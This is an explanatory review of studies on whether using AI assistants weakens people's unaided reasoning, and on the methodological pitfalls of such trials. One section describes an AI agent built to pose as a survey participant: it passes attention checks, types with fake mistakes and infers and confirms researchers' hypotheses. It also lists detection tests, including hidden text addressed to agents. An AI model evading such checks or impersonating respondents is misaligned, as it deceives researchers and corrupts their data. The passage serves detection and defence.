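In the deactivation trial, long-time users were asked to stop. Most researchers who study this question instead give people a model for anything from a few minutes to a few weeks, take it away, and test them alone. People who had the model often do worse on that test than people who never had it, but a low score can have several explanations.

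People who reason worse once the model is taken away may have lost skill, gained less of it than they would have by practising alone, or stopped making an effort. A safeguard that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for another, because a pupil who never learned a method needs more practice, while one who has stopped trying needs a reason to try.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

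*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first two, 354 and 667 people solved fraction problems. In the third, 201 people answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

Participants in one arm had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, the researchers had given the model the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Near the end of the roughly 15-minute session, the sidebar disappeared and everyone worked on three final problems without help. The table shows the results for those three problems. The last column is what remains after the first two.

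| | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment: AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Fractions, first experiment: control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second experiment: AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Fractions, second experiment: control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading: AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading: control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The control arm solved significantly more problems in all three experiments. The AI arm skipped significantly more of them in the first and third, but the difference in the second could be due to chance. The researchers treat skipping as a sign of low persistence. But participants' pay didn't depend on their answers and skipping carried no penalty, so it may also have been a sensible way to finish sooner.

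The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people with the AI could meet that standard by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control arm but only six of the 191 in the AI arm, so the control arm lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people who failed a short pretest that everyone took without help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, which is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

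These results don't show that anyone lost skill, because the control arm would have had an advantage even if using the AI did no harm. Its participants had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, and one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem. Participants also saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, so the control arm, which made more mistakes in practice, saw more solutions.

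Missed practice explains the reading result less convincingly, because five practice questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading. The 13-point gap probably reflects effort or attention more than skill.

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI arm how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in share solved since the pretest |
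|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control arm | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so comparing those who asked for answers with those who asked for hints doesn't establish that answers are harmful and hints are safe. Participants who ignored the assistant worked under much the same conditions as the control arm, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher, probably because they were more able or more motivated to begin with. People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same way. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, too few and too easy to measure how well someone handles harder ones.

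### Does losing the assistant discourage people?

People may also have done worse because losing the assistant annoyed them. To allow for this, in the second and third experiments the researchers gave the control arm a sidebar and then removed it. The sidebar held either three worked solutions that participants had already seen or general tips on reading. Losing these is hardly comparable to losing a tool that solves the problem for you. Participants in the AI arm knew from the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, which should have reduced their surprise, though they didn't know when it would happen.

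The researchers give a fairly similar explanation, suggesting that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. This feeling would matter little if it faded after a short break, but it could do a lot of harm if it lasted and grew with daily use. The experiments can't show which happens, because participants did the final problems right after losing the model. Paying some participants for correct answers would show whether the gap closes when people have a reason to try.

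*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle study, removed help more gently. Participants knew that help would be available only in the middle phase. They had a short break before the final phase, in which they earned 18 cents for each puzzle they solved alone. If the harm comes mostly from surprise or a lack of incentive, it should be smaller in this study.

In each puzzle, people had to put six objects in order using five clues. In the 20-minute middle phase, 42 people worked alone and 82 could request simulated hints, each of which correctly revealed the position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint deducted 0.1 points for 43 people and 0.18 points for the other 39.

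In the final phase, accuracy was about the same in all three arms, but people who had been offered cheap help were slower. They averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked alone and 87 for those who had been offered expensive help. All three arms became faster overall between the first phase and the last, but cheap help may have slowed learning. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help.

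Even that is uncertain, because the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 passes only a lenient test, one-sided and with a 10% threshold. The prices were meant to change how often people asked for help, but that difference (6.7 requests when help was cheap and 3.3 when it was expensive) also passes only the lenient test. By the paper's counts, about 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did, so part of the comparison between arms is between people who all worked alone. The study is too small to show that a gentler removal prevents the harm.

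The researchers used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who hadn't. Teachers, employers and anyone else who judges a person's ability from assisted work are likely to make the same mistake.

### A school course

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot in ordinary mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. They reported the trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which PNAS published in 2025. The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, from the ninth to the eleventh grade, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

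The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes as a version designed with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. Pupils then took an exam without either chatbot.

According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), pupils who had the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice and 17% lower on the exam. These differences are relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks out of 100 on the exam, the plain-chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

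Bastani and colleagues report that GPT Tutor removed most or all of this harm, so pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as pupils who had practised from books. The safeguard was successful, but this result isn't evidence that a chatbot tutor teaches more than a textbook.

Both groups lost a chatbot before the exam, so disappointment at losing one can't easily explain why only the plain-chatbot group did much worse. Losing a source of answers may be more discouraging than losing a source of hints, but GPT Tutor is still a far better comparison than a sidebar of reading tips.

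The trial also randomly assigned people to get hints or answers, a choice the fraction experiments had left to participants. But teachers had contributed only to GPT Tutor, so its help may have been more accurate or better matched to the lessons. The results support the combination of hints and teachers' input, and showing how much the hints contributed would require another arm with hints but no input from teachers.

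Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The pupils were still learning the material, so the result means they learned less than they would have from a textbook, not that they forgot mathematics they already knew.

### Four weeks of judging the news

A chatbot that corrects people could also teach them a skill, especially if it explains its reasons and they use it repeatedly. Rani, Danry and colleagues (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot about the news teaches people to spot fakes on their own. They recruited 105 adults in the US and UK, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

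In weeks zero, two and four, participants judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged it again. Then they judged new headlines without help. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer and had removed the six headlines it got wrong in testing.

With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points within each session. This mostly shows that people will follow a persuasive adviser that is right, since participants who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations.

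The unaided results depend on when participants took the test. Right after they used the chatbot, their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week zero. On the test before each chatbot session, it was 6.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The earlier test is the better measure of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the previous session. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a large improvement is unlikely, but a fall as large as the one after the chatbot is still possible. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people didn't learn to spot fakes, but it doesn't show whether they got worse.

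No group went without the chatbot, which Rani and colleagues list as a limitation. The same people did worse later, but the researchers can't tell whether the chatbot was responsible. Participants may have been bored by the third session. The researchers divided 49 items among the sessions, and the items in later sessions may have been harder. The final test was also longer in weeks two and four because it included two items from the previous session, although the analysis left those items out. A control group would have faced the same boredom and the same items, so comparing the groups would have helped separate these effects from the chatbot's.

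The timing of the decline fits tiredness, or a temporary habit of leaving the checking to someone else, better than it fits lost skill. Lost skill should still be apparent two weeks later, but the decline was clear only right after people had used the chatbot. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had simply become more inclined to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

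Rani and colleagues also looked for conversational strategies that might help people learn. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do worse on fake items during the conversation (r = −0.18) and better afterwards (r = 0.29). This fits the result for GPT Tutor. But the researchers classified conversations by 21 strategies and tested many of them against several outcomes, so some correlations of this size would appear by chance.

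Fang and colleagues (2025) included measures of dependence in a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use. Dependence is a separate outcome from how well people reason without the model, because someone can miss a chatbot badly without reasoning any worse, and someone whose reasoning does get worse may feel no need for it. Giving the same people a dependence questionnaire and a test of their reasoning without the chatbot would show how often dependence and worse reasoning occur together.

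### Nearly three years of mathematics practice

To study longer exposure, researchers can use records of what people did outside an experiment. Rismanchian and colleagues, of the University of California, Irvine and the publisher McGraw Hill, analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform. They had no record of who used AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot because they require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen.

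If chatbots changed how students work, the way they work on word problems should have changed relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Over the next eleven quarters, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students, and 9.0% among middle-school students. There was no detectable change in Grade 5, where children probably have less freedom to use a chatbot.

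Students might have become faster for some other reason, so the researchers looked at a placement test that decides which mathematics course new university students can take. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but didn't fall when it was supervised. This is good evidence that students were getting outside help, most likely from AI.

To measure learning, the researchers used test questions that the platform had chosen at random rather than based on the student's performance. In 6,698 answers from supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). If students used to get 70% of word problems right, that would be a drop to about 64%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

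Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the most direct explanation for this reversal, and that changes in the curriculum, platform or students can't explain it. But the rise and the fall could have different causes. Copying from a chatbot is enough to explain the rise on unsupervised tests. The fall on supervised tests could come from anything that weakened students on word problems in particular, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. An 18-year-old who took the test in 2025 was about 13 when schools closed.

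The researchers found no significant difference between the trends for the two types of problem before ChatGPT. However, the data on supervised answers begin only in mid-2020, so that comparison covers about nine quarters, all during or soon after the pandemic. The study-time data and the placement data also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who copied homework were the ones who got test answers wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there.

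Even if AI caused the whole decline, these students didn't necessarily lose anything they had already learned. Different people took the test each year, so a lower score in 2025 means that year's students had learned less by then than earlier students had.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) is more reassuring. It compared courses that were more and less susceptible to AI, and found no difference in how their failure or withdrawal rates changed after ChatGPT was released. The estimates for failure were close to zero under two ways of adjusting for the pandemic. But course grades often include work done at home, where students can use AI, so students could be learning less without failing more often. Failure rates are therefore weaker evidence about unaided reasoning than supervised tests are.

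### What surveys and chat logs add

Surveys are the cheapest way to study how AI affects people's thinking. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, mostly students, about their use of AI and gave them seven short reasoning questions. People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (r = −0.36).

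With 22 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.68 to +0.07, so there may be no relationship at all. If there is one, it may be because people who find reasoning difficult lose patience more easily, whether or not they use AI. All 22 used ChatGPT, so the study had no non-users for comparison. The study is more useful for describing people's habits. 41% said they try a hard problem before turning to AI, another 41% said they think briefly first, and 14% said they ask AI immediately.

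People may also misreport their use. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. People probably answer more honestly when they have nothing to hide. In the second fraction experiment, where using the assistant was allowed, 84% of those who said they hadn't used it had sent it no messages.

People find it even harder to report what they have learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of their 67 participants as growing more confident in the AI over the four weeks. One of the 18 first said the AI had taught them nothing, and later that it had taught them to compare sources. But average unaided accuracy hadn't improved. Such answers are also hard to classify. The paper uses the same quote from the same participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

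In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies from two collections of real conversations, in which no researcher had set the task. In 368,644 of these replies, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those 368,644 replies.

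This figure covers only checking that is visible in the conversation. Someone who looked up the answer in another tab and then continued would count as accepting it, while someone who typed "Are you sure?" would count as checking, although they were asking the system that had made the claim. People also had little to inspect. By the researchers' count, 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. (A small audit suggests that the 31.9% should be closer to 21%, and the records may omit some sources that users saw on screen.) A low rate of checking may therefore reflect a lack of sources as much as a lack of effort.

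Users checked the model's replies much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or disputed them more than 70% of the time. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. People who question a chatbot's advice about a software fault may accept what it writes for them without comment, so an experiment with a single task can misrepresent their general habits.

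Biswas and Lin analysed separate conversations and didn't follow individual users, so the logs can't be used to tell whether people check less after months of chatbot use. No one tested the users without one, either. Logs would be more informative if volunteers shared several months of conversations and then took a test without the chatbot.

### Lost skill, skill not gained, or less effort?

The table gives the most likely reading of each result, with the comparison that supports it.

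| Evidence | Comparison | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | People randomly assigned to practise alone | Skill not gained, and possibly less effort |
| Reading questions | People randomly assigned to practise alone | Less effort |
| Logic puzzles | Randomly assigned price of help | Slightly slower learning, if any effect |
| School mathematics | Textbooks, and a chatbot that gave hints | Skill not gained |
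| News items | The same people in earlier weeks | Skill not gained, plus a drop after use with no clear cause |
| ALEKS | Graph problems, before and after ChatGPT | Less study time, and perhaps skill not gained |

The evidence is strongest that people fail to gain skills when they use a model, because the school trial had random assignment, a realistic task and a second chatbot for comparison. The evidence that people try less once the model is taken away is more mixed. Skipping rose clearly in two of the three short experiments, but participants in these experiments had nothing to gain by trying. ALEKS students spent less time on problems that a chatbot could do for them, but they still had the chatbot, so this doesn't show they would give up sooner without it.

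None of these studies shows that people lost a skill they already had. The closest result is the 11-point fall among people who used the assistant for answers in the second fraction experiment. But they had chosen to use it that way, and the final problems were harder than those in the pretest. A convincing test would need people who are already good at the task, such as experienced professionals.

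Rani and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. The doctors were performing colonoscopies, and the tool classified images, so it was not a language model. The study was also observational, so another change at the clinics during the same period could have caused the decline.

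## What can make the results of these studies misleading?

Randomized trials avoid the main weakness of the colonoscopy study, but they have others. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run, or were running, studies of how access to a language model changes people's performance. The experts discussed 16 studies, all but one randomized. The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Six dealt with biology, often with its misuse, but most of the problems also arise when researchers compare safeguards.

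Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity they threaten:

- **Construct validity** is whether the study tested and measured what it claims to be about. A study of decision quality lacks it if it only records how satisfied people were.
- **Internal validity** is whether the safeguard caused the difference between the arms.
- **External validity** is whether the result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

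Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. For example, supervising participants in a laboratory protects internal validity but makes the setting less like ordinary use. The interviews show which problems experienced researchers worry about, but they don't measure how often each problem makes a result misleading. Only one of the 16 experts interviewed worked at an AI company.

### A model that changes during the study

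A developer can update a chatbot during a study without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. While designing an experiment, one expert noticed that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available.

If the model is updated during a study and the update reaches every arm at once, the comparison between arms is still fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions of the model. An update causes a bigger problem if the arms run at different times. Suppose researchers test the plain model in March and the model with a warning in May, and an update in April raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 90%. If participants simply copy the model's answers, the warning will seem to have raised their accuracy by ten points. Running all the arms at the same time prevents this error.

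The experts also want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of the model, including its system prompt and safety filters, for as long as a study lasts. Researchers would still depend on the developer's cooperation, and the public may have moved on to another model by the time the results appear. Bo and colleagues kept model changes from affecting their study by generating all the advice beforehand, but this meant participants couldn't ask the model anything.

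### Expectations and skill

People who talk to a chatbot in a study know they are doing so, and their expectations of it can change how they behave. Drug trials avoid this problem by using a placebo, which keeps patients from knowing which treatment they received. The experts suggest not telling the people who grade and analyse the answers which group each participant was in. This prevents biased scoring, but participants still know whether they used a chatbot.

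Trials that compare safeguards can more easily hide their purpose, because everyone has a model and researchers needn't mention the other versions. But a red highlight or a stern warning still hints at what the study is about. Researchers could measure the effect of that hint by giving another group a sham safeguard, such as highlights on random figures. If people are right 60% of the time with the plain model, 64% with random highlights and 70% with highlights on doubtful figures, only six of the ten points gained come from marking the right figures. The sham may stop working after a few questions, once people notice that the highlights are random.

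Participants also vary in their skill with AI. One expert expected complete novices to gain little from a model at first, and more after six months of learning to use it. Random assignment balances skill on average, but arms of 20 people can easily differ by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring skill beforehand and randomizing separately within each level. They can also train everyone first, although trained participants are less like ordinary users.

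Even when a study's arms are balanced, its results may not apply to other groups of people or to later years. Suppose a warning raises novices' accuracy by six points and does nothing for experienced users. The average effect is 4.8 points in a sample with 80% novices and 1.2 points in a sample with 20%. Both averages are correct, but neither predicts the warning's average effect in two years, when there may be fewer novices. Researchers should therefore report the effect at each level of skill.

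### Convenient tasks and people

A trial can test only a few of the ways a model might mislead someone. One expert warned that finding no effect from one of them doesn't rule out effects from the others. A safeguard that helps people spot invented citations may not help when a model leaves out an important fact.

Studies also often use participants who are easier to recruit than the people whose behaviour they are meant to measure. One study of legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Students may rely on a model more than lawyers would because they know less law, or they may rely on it less because they are used to having their work marked, so it is hard to guess whether the study overestimates or underestimates lawyers' reliance.

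The experts propose shared libraries of tasks, which specialists would check for realism before a trial begins. Sharing tasks would spread the cost and make trials easier to compare. But a public library could end up in a model's training data, which would make the model unusually accurate on those tasks.

Another proposal is to use gradual product releases. If a company introduces a feature region by region for technical reasons, researchers can compare users who have it with users who are still waiting. With safeguards, this would let researchers study users making real decisions. However, the company has to cooperate, and its records may not show whether users decided well.

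### When people won't work without AI

Contamination, the use of AI by people assigned to work without it, makes a model's effect look smaller. Suppose a model raises accuracy by 12 points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits as much as the group given the model. The measured difference is then (1 − 0.25) × 12 = 9 points.

Contamination can distort the results of a withdrawal test more. In the earlier four-week example, people who had just lost the model scored 63%, and people who had never had it scored 70%. Suppose one in five of the first group, having grown used to the model, cheats by using a chatbot during the test and scores 95%. That group's average becomes 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 95 = 69.4%, which reduces the measured loss from seven points to 0.6.

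Paskov's experts suggest monitoring the control group, blocking AI websites, lending participants restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Some would then exclude those who admit it. As in abstention trials, analysing everyone in their assigned groups is safer, and researchers can use the admissions to estimate how much the control group's AI use shrank the effect.

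People can also avoid the control condition without breaking any rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw this in its trials of software developers. According to Fortune, it recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 who expected AI to make them faster. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

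METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results alongside the earlier one:

| | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new figures suggest that AI had begun to help at least a little. METR thinks developers did gain more from AI by early 2026, but it considers the figures very weak evidence of how much. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut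 the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept working without AI.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 30%. If the developer withholds two of those four from the trial, the average saving on the remaining eight is 22.5%. The trial can measure that figure correctly, but it is lower than the average across all ten tasks.

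Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they bias the comparison between working with and without AI. In METR's study, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks without AI, the tasks they do finish will make working without it look faster than it is. Timing was also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

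METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but the work would be less realistic than their own projects. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would make it harder to avoid particular tasks, but the developers keenest to use AI would be even less likely to join.

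METR measured speed rather than decision quality, but any trial with an arm that has no model could have the same problem. A trial that compares a plain model with a safeguarded one is less likely to have it, because nobody has to give up AI. But if the safeguard is tiresome, participants may still avoid it in much the same way, by bringing it only their easy questions.

### Online participants who use AI, or are AI

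Many of the trials recruited people online, where researchers can't see who is answering. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish between participants who get some help from a chatbot and those who hand the whole study to an AI agent. In one of their own pilot studies on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Asking people not to use AI isn't enough. In research they cite, up to 24% of participants used a language model after being told not to.

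A program can complete an online survey without human help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one using OpenAI's o4-mini. It adopts a persona, stores its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

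In a randomized trial, careless automated answers mostly make a difference between arms harder to detect, because each arm gets about the same share of them. Automated answers that fit the hypothesis are more dangerous because they could produce an effect that no human participant showed. For example, a program could detect a warning and give the cautious answers that the warning would be expected to produce in people.

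Westwood's experiment doesn't show how often this happens. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing one survey from a link is far easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and past behaviour. A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific has a stake in the answer, and so does Rothschild's team, because one co-author works for the company and Rothschild used to advise it. Westwood also objects that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

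Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence, because they published their tests and first tried them on 211 people in person. Five of their 12 tests distinguished people from AI agents reliably:

- Typing records reveal unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting.
- A "reverse shibboleth" asks for something that a model can do easily but people generally can't.
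- Transparent text, which an agent can read and a person can't see, tells the reader to choose an unlikely option.
- Similar hidden text tells the reader to write something unlikely.
- reCAPTCHA v3 looks for signs that software is operating the browser.

The ordinary attention check wasn't among the five. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of these tests.

| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
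|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

A person at home who pastes in text could also fail, so these rates aren't direct counts of AI agents. Prolific's rate is close enough to the in-person rate that chance could explain the difference. This is mildly reassuring for Bo's trial and others that recruited on Prolific, though a platform's rate can change quickly.

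Respondents who failed a test tended to answer differently from those who passed. When asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After Zhang and colleagues excluded those who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

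The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were, but they never caught one built by a designer who knew the tests and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, and the survey paid $1, so using it at that price would lose money. Researchers can make such agents harder to build by varying their tests and keeping them secret until they have collected the data.

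Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot for only some of their answers. This partial use is the greater danger in a withdrawal test. Blocking paste helps somewhat, and *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that checks keystrokes for signs of AI-assisted cheating. But a person who reads an answer off a phone and types it in may leave few traces. The strongest check that Rilla and colleagues describe is a supervised video session with spoken answers, but this takes staff time and intrudes on participants' privacy. Researchers could instead supervise a random fraction of participants and compare their scores with everyone else's. If the unsupervised participants scored much higher, that would suggest cheating.

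### How dropouts can reverse a result

People drop out of long studies, and more may drop out when a safeguard demands effort than when they use a plain chatbot. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a plain model and 100 to a model that only gives hints, then test everyone without a model after four weeks. Half the people in each group are strong at the task and half are weak, and the hints lower everyone's final score by three points.

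| | Plain model | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Score of strong participants | 80% | 77% |
| Score of weak participants | 50% | 47% |
| Average if everyone takes the test | 65% | 62% |
| Strong participants who stay | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Weak participants who stay | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Average among those who stay | 65.8% | 68.4% |

The hints now appear to raise scores by 2.6 points, because most of the weak participants who had to use them gave up. The completion rates, 95% and 70%, differ no more than those in BIT's trial of the reflective model.

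Paskov's experts suggest reweighting the data. If researchers tested everyone at the start, they can count each of the 20 remaining weak participants 2.5 times, so that they represent the original 50. The average for the hints arm then returns to 62%, the correct figure.

Reweighting works only if the weak participants who stayed are like those who left. Suppose the 20 who stayed were more motivated and scored 55%, while the 30 who left would have scored about 42%. The true average is still 62%, but the reweighted average is 66%, so the hints again look better than the plain model. Researchers couldn't detect this error from their data, because they would have no scores for the participants who left.

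Researchers can avoid the assumption by calculating the lowest and highest possible effects, as BIT did. In the original example, if the missing people could have scored anything from 0% to 100%, the effect of the hints is between −19.6 and +15.4 points. That range is too wide to be useful. It is better to prevent the loss by paying people to take the final test even if they have stopped using the safeguard. Researchers can also try harder to reach a random sample of the dropouts.

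### Simulated participants

The simulations Steinhardt proposed would avoid these problems, because simulated people don't drop out or secretly use a chatbot. But it is hard to know when a simulation behaves enough like a person.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with people's beliefs during a conversation. Participants rated how much they agreed with a claim, such as that social media make people stupid. They then discussed it with GPT-5, which argued against their view, and rated their agreement again after each of its messages. In one analysis, the ratings of 44 people barely changed, while those of another 40 changed by an average of about 44 points out of 100. The second group's ratings shifted a lot early on, then moved part of the way back.

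The researchers then built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention affects the belief that social media make people stupid. When a message arrives, a language model breaks it into claims. Fixed rules raise or lower the probabilities according to the strength of each claim, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. Moore and colleagues compared this simulation with an ordinary language model told to role-play the person, and with one that also received a description of the network.

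| | Bayesian simulation | Ordinary language model | Language model with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness out of 100 (real people: 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Error in predicting a real person's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |

The Bayesian simulation did best in the first row, but the judge was another language model. In the second row, the three simulations are nearly equal, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot. All three predicted a person's final beliefs slightly better than another person with similar starting beliefs did (0.151). This probably reflects how much people vary more than how good the simulations are.

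The last row compares GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Repetition swayed both language models more than GPT-5's arguments did. For example, the ordinary model's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet hardly changed after GPT-5's arguments but rose from 3% to 92% after repetition. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, repetition came first or second with the language models and last with the Bayesian simulation. A developer who tested safeguards on the ordinary model could therefore defend against the wrong persuader. However, Moore and colleagues assumed that real people would resist repetition and did not test this, because the persuader in their human experiments was always GPT-5.

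Simulations don't help much with long-term effects. A simulated person loses skill only if the researcher writes in a rule for losing it. If the rule removes one point a week, the simulation will show a loss of four points after four weeks. To check the rule, researchers need to follow real people for four weeks, which would answer the question for that period without the simulation. Moore and colleagues leave the durability of belief change to future work.

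Simulations are more useful before a trial. Paskov's experts suggest using AI agents in pilot studies to find confusing instructions or tasks that participants could game. But *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* warns that simulated answers can vary less than people's and can't replace human samples for estimating how people respond to a treatment. The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If simulated scores have a standard deviation 30% too small, researchers who use them to choose a sample size will recruit about half as many people as the trial needs (0.7² = 0.49).

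### Do results obtained with GPT-4o apply to newer models?

Much of the evidence comes from studies of GPT-4o or models of a similar age. Paskov and colleagues note that each trial estimates the effect of one model, for one group of people, on one task, at one time. Readers often want to know something else, such as what will happen when a new model is released and people have become better at using it.

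Newer models may be wrong less often. A safeguard that makes people more cautious can then do more harm than good, as earlier examples showed. Newer models may also argue more convincingly for their errors. Suppose a safeguard makes people reject an extra 20 of every 100 wrong answers and an extra four of every 100 right ones. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 two-option questions on which the person and the model disagree.

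| | Extra errors caught | Right answers lost | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, wrong in 300 cases | 60 | 28 | +32 |
| Newer model, wrong in 100 cases | 20 | 36 | −16 |
| Newer model, wrong in 100 cases and harder to doubt | 10 | 36 | −26 |

In the last row, better arguments have halved the share of wrong answers that the safeguard helps people catch. Researchers who tested only the older model would recommend a safeguard that leads to more wrong decisions with the newer one.

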